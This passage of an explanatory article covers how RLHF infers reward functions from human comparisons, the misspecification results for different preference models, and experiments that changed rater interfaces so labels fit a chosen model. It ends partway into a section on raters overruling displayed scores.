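# Changing how people compare behaviors so that their answers fit a reward learner's preference model

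## How a learner turns human comparisons into a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system toward a goal that nobody has written as a formula. People look at pairs of examples of the system's behavior and say which they prefer. An algorithm uses their answers to infer a numerical score for behavior, and the system then trains to get a high score. Engineers have used RLHF on simulated robots, game-playing agents and the language models behind chatbots.

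Inferring a reward function from comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose. When someone prefers one clip of a robot to another, their choice follows some rule that connects what they care about to their answer, and an algorithm that assumes a different rule can learn the wrong reward function. Most researchers who worry about this have looked for a better rule for the algorithm to assume. A newer approach changes how people choose, using extra information on the screen, a training session, a differently worded question or written instructions, so that their answers follow the rule the algorithm already assumes.

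### From clips to a reward function

Reinforcement learning treats behavior as a sequence of steps. At each step, an agent (such as a program that steers a vehicle) is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a next state. A reward function gives each step a number, and the agent trains to maximize the total. In the textbook version, a designer writes the reward function. In RLHF, the learner instead has to estimate the reward function of a person, called the rater, from the rater's judgments of short stretches of behavior, called segments.

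Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularized the procedure that most later work follows. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of clips that were each one to two seconds long. They could choose one clip, rate the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. They took three to five seconds per pair on average.

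Three processes ran in parallel. In the first, the agent acted and trained on the current reward estimate. The second drew pairs of segments from the agent's behavior and sent them to the contractors, and the third refitted the estimate to all the answers so far. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach new behaviors such as a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than numerical scores, and they were just as useful for training the learner.

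The refitting works as follows. Each answer goes into a database as two segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, with a pair of numbers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If the rater chose $\sigma_1$, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$; a tie puts 0.5 on each; Christiano and colleagues threw out the pairs that raters could not compare. The learner then looks for the reward estimate $\hat r$ that makes this quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

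$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r) \,\big]$$

Here $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ is the probability that a rater whose reward function was $\hat r$ would pick $\sigma_1$. If the human rater picked $\sigma_1$, the pair adds about 0.11 to the loss when that answer had a probability of 0.9 under $\hat r$, and about 2.30 when it had a probability of 0.1. Confident wrong predictions therefore increase the loss the most. The learner adjusts $\hat r$ to reduce the total loss, making the answers in the database as probable as it can.

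None of this can run until somebody specifies $P$. That specification is the preference model, and nearly everyone gives it the same outer shape, a logistic curve:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)]}}$$

The function $f$ reduces a segment to a single number. If two segments have equal numbers, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If one number is higher by 1, the rater picks that segment with probability 0.73. This probability rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and to more than 0.99 for a difference of 5. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. The Elo system in chess is a related model that uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

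Some versions multiply $f$ by a constant for how consistently people choose. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) calls this constant $\beta$ and treats it as a measure of human rationality. Many papers leave it out, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The size of a learned reward therefore combines how much a rater cares with how consistently the rater answers.

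The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same fitting method for language models, with one score for each whole response. A response usually counts as a single step, and the choice of $f$ then makes little difference (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). The choice matters when behavior spans many steps and the rater sees only some of them.

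### Values, choice rule and label

A rater's values are distinct from the rule the rater uses to turn them into a choice, and both are distinct from the label recorded in the database. The learner receives only the label.

A chess example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows the difference between what a rater values, the rule they use to choose, and the label they give. A rater who cares only about winning compares two clips from the middle of a game. Neither clip includes a win, but the rater prefers the left one because the player in it captures the opponent's queen and will probably go on to win. The rater values winning, the choice rule includes a forecast of the rest of the game, and the label is "left". A learner built on the assumption that raters judge only what happens inside the clip would infer that this rater likes capturing queens for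 its own sake.

Raters also sometimes mislabel a comparison, even when one segment is far better than the other. The logistic curve alone gives such errors almost no probability, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time. This changes a predicted probability $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$, which cannot exceed 0.95.

A rater may also label a comparison without having any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences, and worry more about judgments of harm, neutrality or appropriateness. The models below all assume that the rater has a reward function and consults it.

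### Three preference models

Preference models for segments differ mainly in $f$. The oldest and still the most common choice is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$$

In the preference model that Christiano and colleagues used, the rater adds up the reward in each behavior from the first frame to the last. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) observes that most of the literature still uses this model.

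*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives counterexamples to the partial return model. In a task where every step has a reward of −1, one segment takes two steps along the best route, and another takes two steps that leave the agent farther from the goal. Both have a partial return of −2, so a rater who followed partial return would choose between them at random, which hardly anyone would do. In another example, a speeding car heads straight for a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while a second car escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clip, so partial return favors the car that is about to crash.

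What both examples leave out is the value of being in one place and not another. Two quantities capture it. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterward. The gap between them is what that one action gave up. Regret adds up these gaps:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

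A segment has zero regret if every decision in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. Lower regret is better, so the regret model sets $f$ to negative regret. In the two-step example, the segments have regrets of 0 and 4, so a rater who followed the regret model would almost always pick the efficient one.

Change in expected return compares the agent's prospects before and after:

$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

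This is the reward collected along the way, plus the best value reachable from the last state, minus the best value reachable from the first. It measures how things turned out rather than how well the agent decided, which is what regret measures.

When transitions are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, the two come to the same thing. An action's expected total is then simply its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Put that into the formula for regret and the values of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

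$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \sum_t r_t - V^*(s_{\text{end}})$$

This is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, so the two models assign the same probabilities to every comparison. If the two segments also begin in the same state and both run to the end of the task, partial return gives those probabilities too, because no reward comes after the segments. Much of the problem with partial return therefore comes from cutting behavior into clips.

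### A coin that is not worth the detour

A simplified version of the delivery task in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments shows how much the models can differ. A vehicle loses 1 point with every move and gains 50 for reaching the goal. One cell holds a coin worth 1 point, so moving into that cell gives a net reward of 0. The coin stays in place, so the vehicle can return to it any number of times, but never for a net gain. The start is 5 moves from the goal, with no coin on the way, so $V^*$ at the start is 50 − 5 = 45.

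In segment A the vehicle makes 3 moves toward the goal, for a partial return of −3. It ends 2 moves short of the goal, where $V^*$ is 48. The regret is 0 because −3 + 48 equals 45, the value of $V^*$ at the start of the segment.

In segment B, the vehicle steps onto the coin cell, which is 6 moves from the goal, then back to the start, then onto the coin cell again. The first and third moves each have a reward of 0 and the second has a reward of −1, so the partial return is −1. The segment ends on the coin cell, where $V^*$ is 44, and −1 + 44 = 43, which is 2 less than $V^*$ at the start. Each step onto the coin cell loses 1, and the step back loses nothing because it is the best move from the coin cell.

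B's partial return is 2 points higher than A's, so a rater who judged by partial return would pick B with probability 0.88. A's regret is 2 points lower than B's, so a rater who judged by regret would pick A with probability 0.88. The two raters would usually give opposite labels even if they agreed about every reward.

Suppose the label is A. Given the true rewards, the regret model assigns that label a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13, while the partial return model assigns it 0.12, for a loss of 2.13. A learner that uses the partial return model can reduce this loss only by changing its reward estimate, for instance by underestimating the coin's reward. Averaging the loss over many labels gives a measure of conformance, which is how well a preference model predicts raters' choices when given the true reward function. Experimenters can compute conformance when they have taught raters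 the rewards, but not with ordinary raters, whose reward functions nobody can inspect.

### A winning lottery ticket

When outcomes depend on chance, regret and change in expected return differ. For example, a lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100 returns 0.1 on average, so a buyer loses 0.9 on average. Not buying is worth 0, so it is the better decision, and buying has a regret of 0.9.

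Suppose the ticket wins. The buyer has paid 1 and received 100, so the change in expected return is +99. The regret is still 0.9, the same as for a losing ticket, because the draw doesn't change how good the decision to buy was. Through luck, the buyer received 99.9 more than expected, and subtracting the regret of 0.9 gives the change of 99.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
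|---|---|---|---|
| A: three moves toward the goal | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: coin, back, coin again | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Buys a ticket and wins | +99 | 0.9 | +99 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When comparing the winner with the person who bought nothing, a rater whose preferences follow change in expected return will pick the winner practically every time. A rater whose preferences follow regret will pick the person who bought nothing with probability 0.71. Neither answer seems wrong, because "Which do you prefer?" could mean either whose outcome was better or who made the more sensible decision. The learner needs to know which meaning the rater had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a learner could use both kinds of answer, since it can learn from judgments of outcomes that winning beats losing and from judgments of decisions that the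 ticket was a bad buy.

### Two responses to a mismatch

If raters choose by one rule and the learner assumes another, researchers can change the learner's rule to match theirs. Knox and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a regret model, which predicted the human labels they collected better than partial return did. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to language models that reason in steps, on the premise that people judge unfinished reasoning by where they think it is heading.

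To judge by regret, though, a rater has to know what the best possible behavior would have been. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure quickly. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will approve of a move to the left. If the learner is built on the true layout and on the assumption that the rater knows it, it will infer that the rater values something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's own model, the bootstrapped return, adds the future value that the rater believes the last state has, correctly or not, to the partial return. The learner estimates these beliefs along with the rewards. Assmus and colleagues also require less knowledge from the rater, who needs only a rough idea of how the agent on the screen will carry on if it keeps behaving as it does now.

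The alternative is to leave the model alone and change how people choose. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people can probably judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or interface design might influence which they use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (posted January 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) developed this idea into a research program. They choose a target model, then design the training and interface so that raters follow it, without trying to alter what the raters value. They argue that this would be useful even with a perfect description of how people choose, because another model might be easier to compute with, need fewer labels or have better guarantees.

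## Why a wrong assumption about raters damages the learned reward

To estimate what raters value from their labels alone, a learner has to assume how they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that a learner needs some assumption of this kind however much behavior it observes.

### One choice, several explanations

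Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, including the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward function is.

The argument concerns actions in general, including a choice between two clips. For example, a rater might always pick a clip of a robot carrying a cup slowly over one of the robot carrying it quickly.

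| Reward for slow | Reward for fast | How the rater chooses | What a robot trained on these rewards does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Carries the cup slowly |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the lower reward | Carries the cup quickly |
| 0 | 0 | Picks the slow clip regardless | Either |

All three rows predict the rater's choices perfectly, so repeating the comparison cannot distinguish them. The labels don't rule out even the second row, because a rater who had misread which button means "better" would fit it exactly. Most people would dismiss that row because of what they already know about people.

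A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. Explanations like the third row are simpler than the true one, which has to describe the person's biases. (This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language.) The resulting harm could be large, because whatever policy a system follows, the observations are compatible with some reward function under which the policy's shortfall is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

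Assuming a specific choice rule removes this ambiguity. If the rater follows the logistic rule and picks the slow clip 88 percent of the time, the slow clip's number must be higher by 2, and only the first row has the right direction. Steering raters toward the assumed rule is one way to make the assumption true.

Training raters to use a preference rule works only if they follow the rule and their values don't change. If a rater has learned to judge by partial return but still sometimes looks ahead, the learned reward will partly reflect what the rater expects to happen later. If training has made coins seem more important to a rater than before, the rater may follow the rule perfectly, but the learner will recover the changed values. Either problem may be undetectable from the labels alone.

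### How fast small errors grow

No assumption about people is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the assumption leads to only a small error in the learned reward. Most of the theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers rewards from what a person does in a task. The theorems do not apply directly to comparisons, but the problem has the same structure.

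Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. For any dataset and any assumed model of the person, the person's true behavior can be arbitrarily close to the model in every state and still lead to a badly wrong reward estimate, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues prove this by changing the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset and almost nowhere else. They reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

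The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the estimate, and $c$ for how sharply the probability of the observed actions curves as the parameters change. Then

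$$\text{average of } \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average divergence between person and model})$$

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving it halves the bound. But when $c$ is close to zero, the bound allows large errors even for a good model. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition altogether.

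Their experiments gave encouraging results. They simulated people who underestimated chance or cared too much about the near future, and then collected play from ten real people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The error in the learned reward fell without sudden jumps as the learner's model changed from a near-perfect player to one more like these people. But the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the learner had few ways to mistake a person's habits for what they valued.

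Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close by that measure, even though agents maximizing them would do opposite things. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They proved that no model in which behavior varies continuously with reward can guarantee that small deviations from the model cause only small errors.

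Under the logistic rule, even a small deviation from the assumed choice probabilities can damage the learned reward. If one segment's number is 0.004 higher than the other's, the rater picks it with probability 0.501. If it is 0.004 lower, the probability is 0.499, so a deviation of 0.2 percentage points is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

Skalse and Abate also examined errors in a model's settings. Assuming the wrong level of randomness is harmless because it only rescales the reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling within limits on the reward's size. But for the standard models, even the slightest error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.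 The same holds for errors about how actions lead to new states. Both results are a concern for anyone who wants raters to judge by regret, because regret depends on the discount rate and on how actions lead to new states.

Finding the best policies is easier than ranking all policies correctly. The post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that a learner assuming noisy rationality will still find the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, but it may rank the other policies incorrectly.

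The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that covers every reward function and every small deviation, while Hong and colleagues study what happens on average when behavior is smooth. Real raters' deviations are neither adversarial nor random, and theory alone is not enough to tell which result describes them better.

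*Human irrationality* (2021) found in its tests that assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes the person plans further ahead infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. A learner that correctly models the person as shortsighted would not make this mistake. Raters therefore don't have to choose rationally, as long as the learner has an accurate model of how they choose.

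### Errors that more labels do not fix

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies comparisons in which raters count the reward in a clip plus the future value of its last state, but the learner assumes they count only the reward in the clip (the partial return). If raters compare single steps from the same starting state and the learner's reward depends only on the state, then with unlimited labels the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the learner mistakes a means for an end, as in the chess example.

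In their three-state example, an agent waits in a common state until it can move to an intermediate state, where each step has a reward of −1. From there it can stay put or go on to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 1,000. Each circuit then earns 999 in 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is 50 instead of −1, staying there appears to earn 50 per step and the circuit only about 10.3. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step forever, which is the lowest average any policy can get.

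Marklund and colleagues deliberately made this environment fragile by making the goal hard to revisit and the promising state easy to stay in. They expect the same problem in more realistic environments with those properties but have not proved it.

Pooling raters causes another mismatch, which remains even if every rater is made to follow the logistic rule perfectly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) considers a population in which a majority slightly prefers an option and a minority strongly opposes it. Suppose 70 percent of raters value the option 1 unit more than the alternative and 30 percent value it 10 units less. The average difference is −2.3, but the majority picks the option 73 percent of the time and the minority almost never does. The option is therefore chosen 51 percent of the time overall, and the learner assigns it a slightly higher reward than the alternative.

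Choices can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a constructed example in which raters pick answer b over d 98 percent of the time, d over c 94 percent, and c over b 64 percent. The example also has a fourth answer, a. When raters compare an answer from {a, b} with one from {c, d}, the log-odds of their choices favor {a, b} on average, but the best-fitting logistic reward is higher on average for {c, d}.

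Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give a formal bound that separates two sources of error. One term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The other comes from the learner's inaccurate model of a partially observed world, and more comparisons do not remove it. Although their result concerns a wrong model of the world rather than of how raters choose, the lesson is similar, since extra labels reduce sampling error but do not correct a wrong model.

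### When raters follow the rule and the reward is still unclear

Perfect conformance is not always enough. Take partial return and add a constant $k$ to the reward for every step. A segment of $n$ steps then has a partial return that is $nk$ higher. For two segments of equal length, the difference is

$$\Big(\sum_t r_t^{(1)} + nk\Big) - \Big(\sum_t r_t^{(2)} + nk\Big) = \sum_t r_t^{(1)} - \sum_t r_t^{(2)}$$

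The constant cancels, every choice probability stays the same, and no number of labels can reveal $k$.

Adding a constant to every step's reward does no harm if all episodes last equally long, because each total rises by the same amount. If episodes can end early, the constant can change which behavior is best. In the delivery task, adding 2 to every step raises the partial returns of the three-move segments A and B from −3 and −1 to 3 and 5. The gap is still 2, so a rater who follows partial return still picks B with probability 0.88. But an ordinary move now earns 1 instead of losing 1, so the vehicle does best by driving forever without arriving.

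Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments. The partial return model performed extremely badly in grid tasks that could end early, until they added a workaround. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

They also proved that partial return can fail in tasks with random outcomes if raters make no errors. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so the labels are identical. Occasional errors would help, because their frequency shows how large the differences in partial return are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has a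 related result about people who are still learning a task. In general, their behavior reveals only the preferred action in each state, and bounding the error in the whole reward function requires a stronger assumption about how they err.

The regret model does better here. Knox and colleagues proved that if raters follow it, unlimited labels covering every pair of segments identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are best, it also changes their regret, and therefore the labels.

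That guarantee requires the learner to use the regret model too. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where raters judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return. A reward equal to each step's negative regret then fits the labels perfectly. Unchanged, this reward is safe in the same environment, because the highest possible total is zero and only optimal behavior reaches it. But the reward fits the labels equally well with a constant added to every step. In the delivery task, driving onto the coin cell and back has a regret of 1, so adding 0.6 per step would make the vehicle gain 0.2 on every two-step round trip.

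### Choosing a rule or describing people better

These results give a reason to choose a preference model for what can be learned from its labels, not only for how well it describes people. In part of their analysis, Knox and colleagues asked which model we would want people to use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used that question to argue for steering people toward a chosen model, which they said could allow simpler algorithms, fewer labels and better guarantees.

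No single model has all of these advantages. Partial return is simple to compute, since the learner only adds up its current reward estimates, but it has the constant-shift problem. Regret has the stronger guarantee, but a learner that uses it directly must recompute the best possible behavior each time its reward estimate changes. Contrastive preference learning, a method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, avoids that step by learning a policy straight from regret-based choices. The case for steering therefore depends on which model a project picks and why.

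The alternative is to model people more accurately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to include known habits in the model, such as discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future, or disliking risk. Other researchers have tried to learn the choice rule from data and run into serious practical difficulties. Learning the rule and the reward together from the same behavior brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Better prediction alone is not enough, because a model can predict what people do and still be wrong about the unobserved values behind it, as Steinhardt and Evans point out.

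Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of people will ever be free of error, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same point to argue for bringing people's choices closer to the model. But trained raters will not follow a rule perfectly either, and the sensitivity results apply to whatever mismatch remains. Unlike advocates of better modeling, advocates of steering raters also have to show that they changed how raters choose without changing what raters value.

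## Showing raters the reward or regret of each segment

The most direct way to get raters to follow a target model is to calculate each segment's reward or regret, whichever the model uses, and show it to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this first. They call it a proof of concept because the calculation uses the true reward function, which real projects don't have. Their later experiments, on training raters and rewording the question, use much the same task and measures.

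### The delivery task

The task comes from Knox and colleagues. A yellow van drives on a 10-by-10 grid, moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time. The reward for a move adds up whatever applies to it:

| What the van meets | Reward |
|---|---|
| White road | −1 |
| Brick road | −2 |
| Coin | +1 |
| Roadblock | −1 |
| Destination (ends the episode) | +50 |
| Sheep (ends the episode) | −50 |

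A van that drives into a house or off the edge stays where it is and still receives the penalty for the road surface. The best plan from every cell ends at the destination, but the best route there is often hard to see. Knox and colleagues wanted people to recognize bad driving easily but struggle to work out the best driving, as in many real tasks. The task is therefore a hard test for the regret model, which assumes that raters know how good the best route is.

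To measure conformance, the experimenters teach raters the reward function. Raters read instructions that express the rewards in dollars and set the goal of making the most money. Between sets of instructions, they drive the van themselves on practice maps that each introduce one or two ideas. Raters therefore adopt the "true" reward function for the session, and it may have little to do with what they care about.

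Raters then see two short paths side by side. They choose one path or answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discard the "can't tell" answers. Each path has three moves, or fewer if the van reaches the destination or a sheep first. Each rater in the display experiment labeled 35 to 50 pairs.

Afterward, raters take a survey that tests whether they understood the task, with questions such as what happens when the van hits a sheep and whether entering the brick area is ever a good choice. In the display experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped everyone who scored below 4.5 out of 7 or had ever preferred a path that ended at a sheep to one that did not. They then lost the excluded data through an error, so the number of people removed is unknown. A similar filter removed 19 of 49 raters in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. The results therefore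 describe only people who understood the game, and many recruits did not understand it even though it is fairly simple.

### Measuring conformance and reward learning

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure conformance in two ways. One is the average cross-entropy loss under the target model, computed with the true rewards. They scale these rewards by the positive constant that gives the lowest loss, so the result does not depend on a guess about how consistently people choose.

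The other measure is noiseless accuracy, which doesn't use the logistic curve. It is the share of labels that match those of a rater who always picks the segment with the higher partial return, or the lower regret. A label that contradicts a 1-point difference lowers the accuracy as much as one that contradicts a 50-point difference.

To measure reward learning, the researchers hide the true rewards from the learner. They split the labels at random into training sets of equal size, fit a reward function to each set and find the best policy for that reward function. They then score the policy by the true rewards:

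$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{V_\pi - V_U}{V^* - V_U}$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's average return over all starting positions, $V_U$ is the average for a van that moves at random, and $V^*$ is the best possible average. If random driving averaged −60 and the best driving averaged 40, a policy that averaged 32 would score 0.92. Scores above 0.9 count as near-optimal, and the researchers measure the share of training sets that produce a near-optimal policy. They repeat the random split ten times for each size of training set.

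Learning the reward is easier here than in most applications because the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as brick and coins, and the learner only has to find the weights.

### What each group saw

The three groups in the display experiment differed only in their labeling screens. During practice, they all saw the same figures while they drove, including their "score" (partial return) and "opportunity cost" (regret). The instructions explained opportunity cost as the least money lost by taking this route instead of the best one.

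One group saw each path's score, broken down into its components. Another saw the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves made so far, and the difference between them, which is the opportunity cost. The control group saw only the two paths. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told the first two to use the figures.

Segments A and B from the coin example show how much the screens could differ. In A, the agent makes three moves toward the goal, while in B it drives back and forth over a coin.

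| Group | Raters | Figure for A | Figure for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 39 | Score −3 | Score −1 |
| Regret | 43 | Opportunity cost 0 | Opportunity cost 2 |
| Control | 42 | None | None |

### How far the labels moved

Both displays made the labels fit their target preference models much better. Noiseless accuracy for partial return was 48.6 percent in the control group and 75.3 percent among raters who saw the score. For regret, it was 55.9 percent in the control group and 75.8 percent among raters who saw the regret. The cross-entropy loss also fell for both target models, and all of these differences were statistically significant. But the tests treat every label as independent, and labels from the same rater probably aren't, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

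Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also plotted raters' choices against the difference in partial return and the difference in how much each path improved the van's prospects. Both affected choices in the control group and the regret group. As expected, prospects mattered much less to raters who saw the score.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate because the groups labeled different mixes of pairs. After the first round, the researchers collected a second round of pairs in which only one path ended early. These pairs help the partial return model, which otherwise cannot detect a constant added to every reward. Second-round pairs made up 46 percent of the partial return group's pairs (1,173 of 2,532), 41 percent of the regret group's (1,030 of 2,531), and 21 percent of the control group's (375 of 1,793).

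Many second-round pairs are probably easy, since reaching the destination or a sheep changes a path's score by 50 points. If the accuracy figures include both rounds, some of the improvement could come from the easier mix. A rough calculation limits how much. Suppose that every group matched the target model on all second-round pairs. The control group's 48.6 percent would then imply 35 percent accuracy on first-round pairs, and the same raters would have scored about 65 percent on the partial return group's mix. The mix could therefore explain at most 16 or 17 points of the 27-point rise. The same calculation for regret gives at most 11 points of a 20-point rise. If the pairs within each round were comparable across groups, the displays still account for at least 9 or 10 points each. (The training and question experiments avoid this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs.)

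### What happened to the learned rewards

When the learner assumed partial return, labels from raters who had seen the score led to near-optimal driving more often than control labels did. This held for every training set size except the largest, where the two did equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a similar pattern for regret. They judged these results from the curves, without a statistical test. Small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a difference, because there are fewer training sets at larger sizes and the ten splits reuse the same labels.

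The mix of pairs is a bigger concern for the learned rewards than it was for conformance. Before comparing groups, the researchers randomly reduced each dataset to 1,793 labels. This would leave the proportions about the same, so the partial return group's training sets would have contained about twice as many early-ending pairs as the control group's. Knox and colleagues had found that without such pairs, a learner assuming partial return did worse than random driving in this task. The extra pairs may therefore have contributed to the better learned rewards, along with the display. This is less of a concern for the regret result, because the regret model does not need such pairs.

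With the largest number of labels, the learner did just as well on the control labels, even though they fitted partial return poorly. This may be because control raters leaned toward regret, and a learner that treats regret-based labels as partial-return labels can still end up driving well in the same environment. In this task, showing raters the score may mainly have reduced the number of labels needed.

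### Did the display just teach the rewards better?

Even if all of these numbers are right, the raters may not have changed how they chose. Some may have forgotten that brick carries a penalty of 2, and seeing the figures may have reminded them. Their labels would then fit the target model better because they knew the rewards better, and a clearer tutorial might have worked just as well.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the comprehension survey had already removed people who did not understand the rewards. More importantly, if one group had understood the rewards better, its labels should have fitted best under both preference models. Instead, the labels that best fitted the partial return model came from raters who saw the score, and those that best fitted the regret model came from raters who saw the opportunity cost. The researchers accept that better knowledge of the rewards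 could explain some of the effect, but they expect that part to be small.

The second reply is convincing for partial return, because raters who saw the score paid less attention to where the van would end up. Remembering the price of brick better would not cause that.

The case is weaker for regret. The opportunity cost shows raters how good the best route is, which the tutorial could not do. Control raters already considered the van's prospects, but had to estimate them by eye on a map that made this difficult. The display may therefore have helped raters apply a rule they were already trying to follow. That still counts as better conformance, and a learner would benefit in the same way. But this effect differs from persuading people to adopt a new rule, and there is less reason to expect it from an intervention that gives raters no new information.

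### The quarter of labels that did not match

About a quarter of the labels did not match the displayed figures. The experiment was not designed to find out why, but several explanations are plausible.

The target model predicts some mismatches. Under the logistic rule, raters sometimes pick the worse segment when the figures are close, and ordinary three-move paths often differ by only a few points. Raters who followed the logistic rule exactly could therefore have a noiseless accuracy well below 100 percent. Raters could also answer "same" when they thought a small difference did not matter.

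Other raters may have judged by eye, since nobody had told them to use the figures. They would then have made the same mistakes as the control group. Some may have seen the figures and disagreed with them. A score of −1 for circling a coin does not make circling look better than driving toward the destination.

The logistic curve already allows for random slips on close pairs, but consistent disagreement with the score departs from the target model and would push the learned reward in a particular direction.

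### When raters overrule the score

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of that kind of disagreement. The researchers asked five volunteers to compare animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Above each animation, the screen showed the total reward that the simulator had given the segment. The researchers wanted a decision on every pair, so they asked volunteers to avoid ties and offered these totals as a reference for pairs that were hard to decide.

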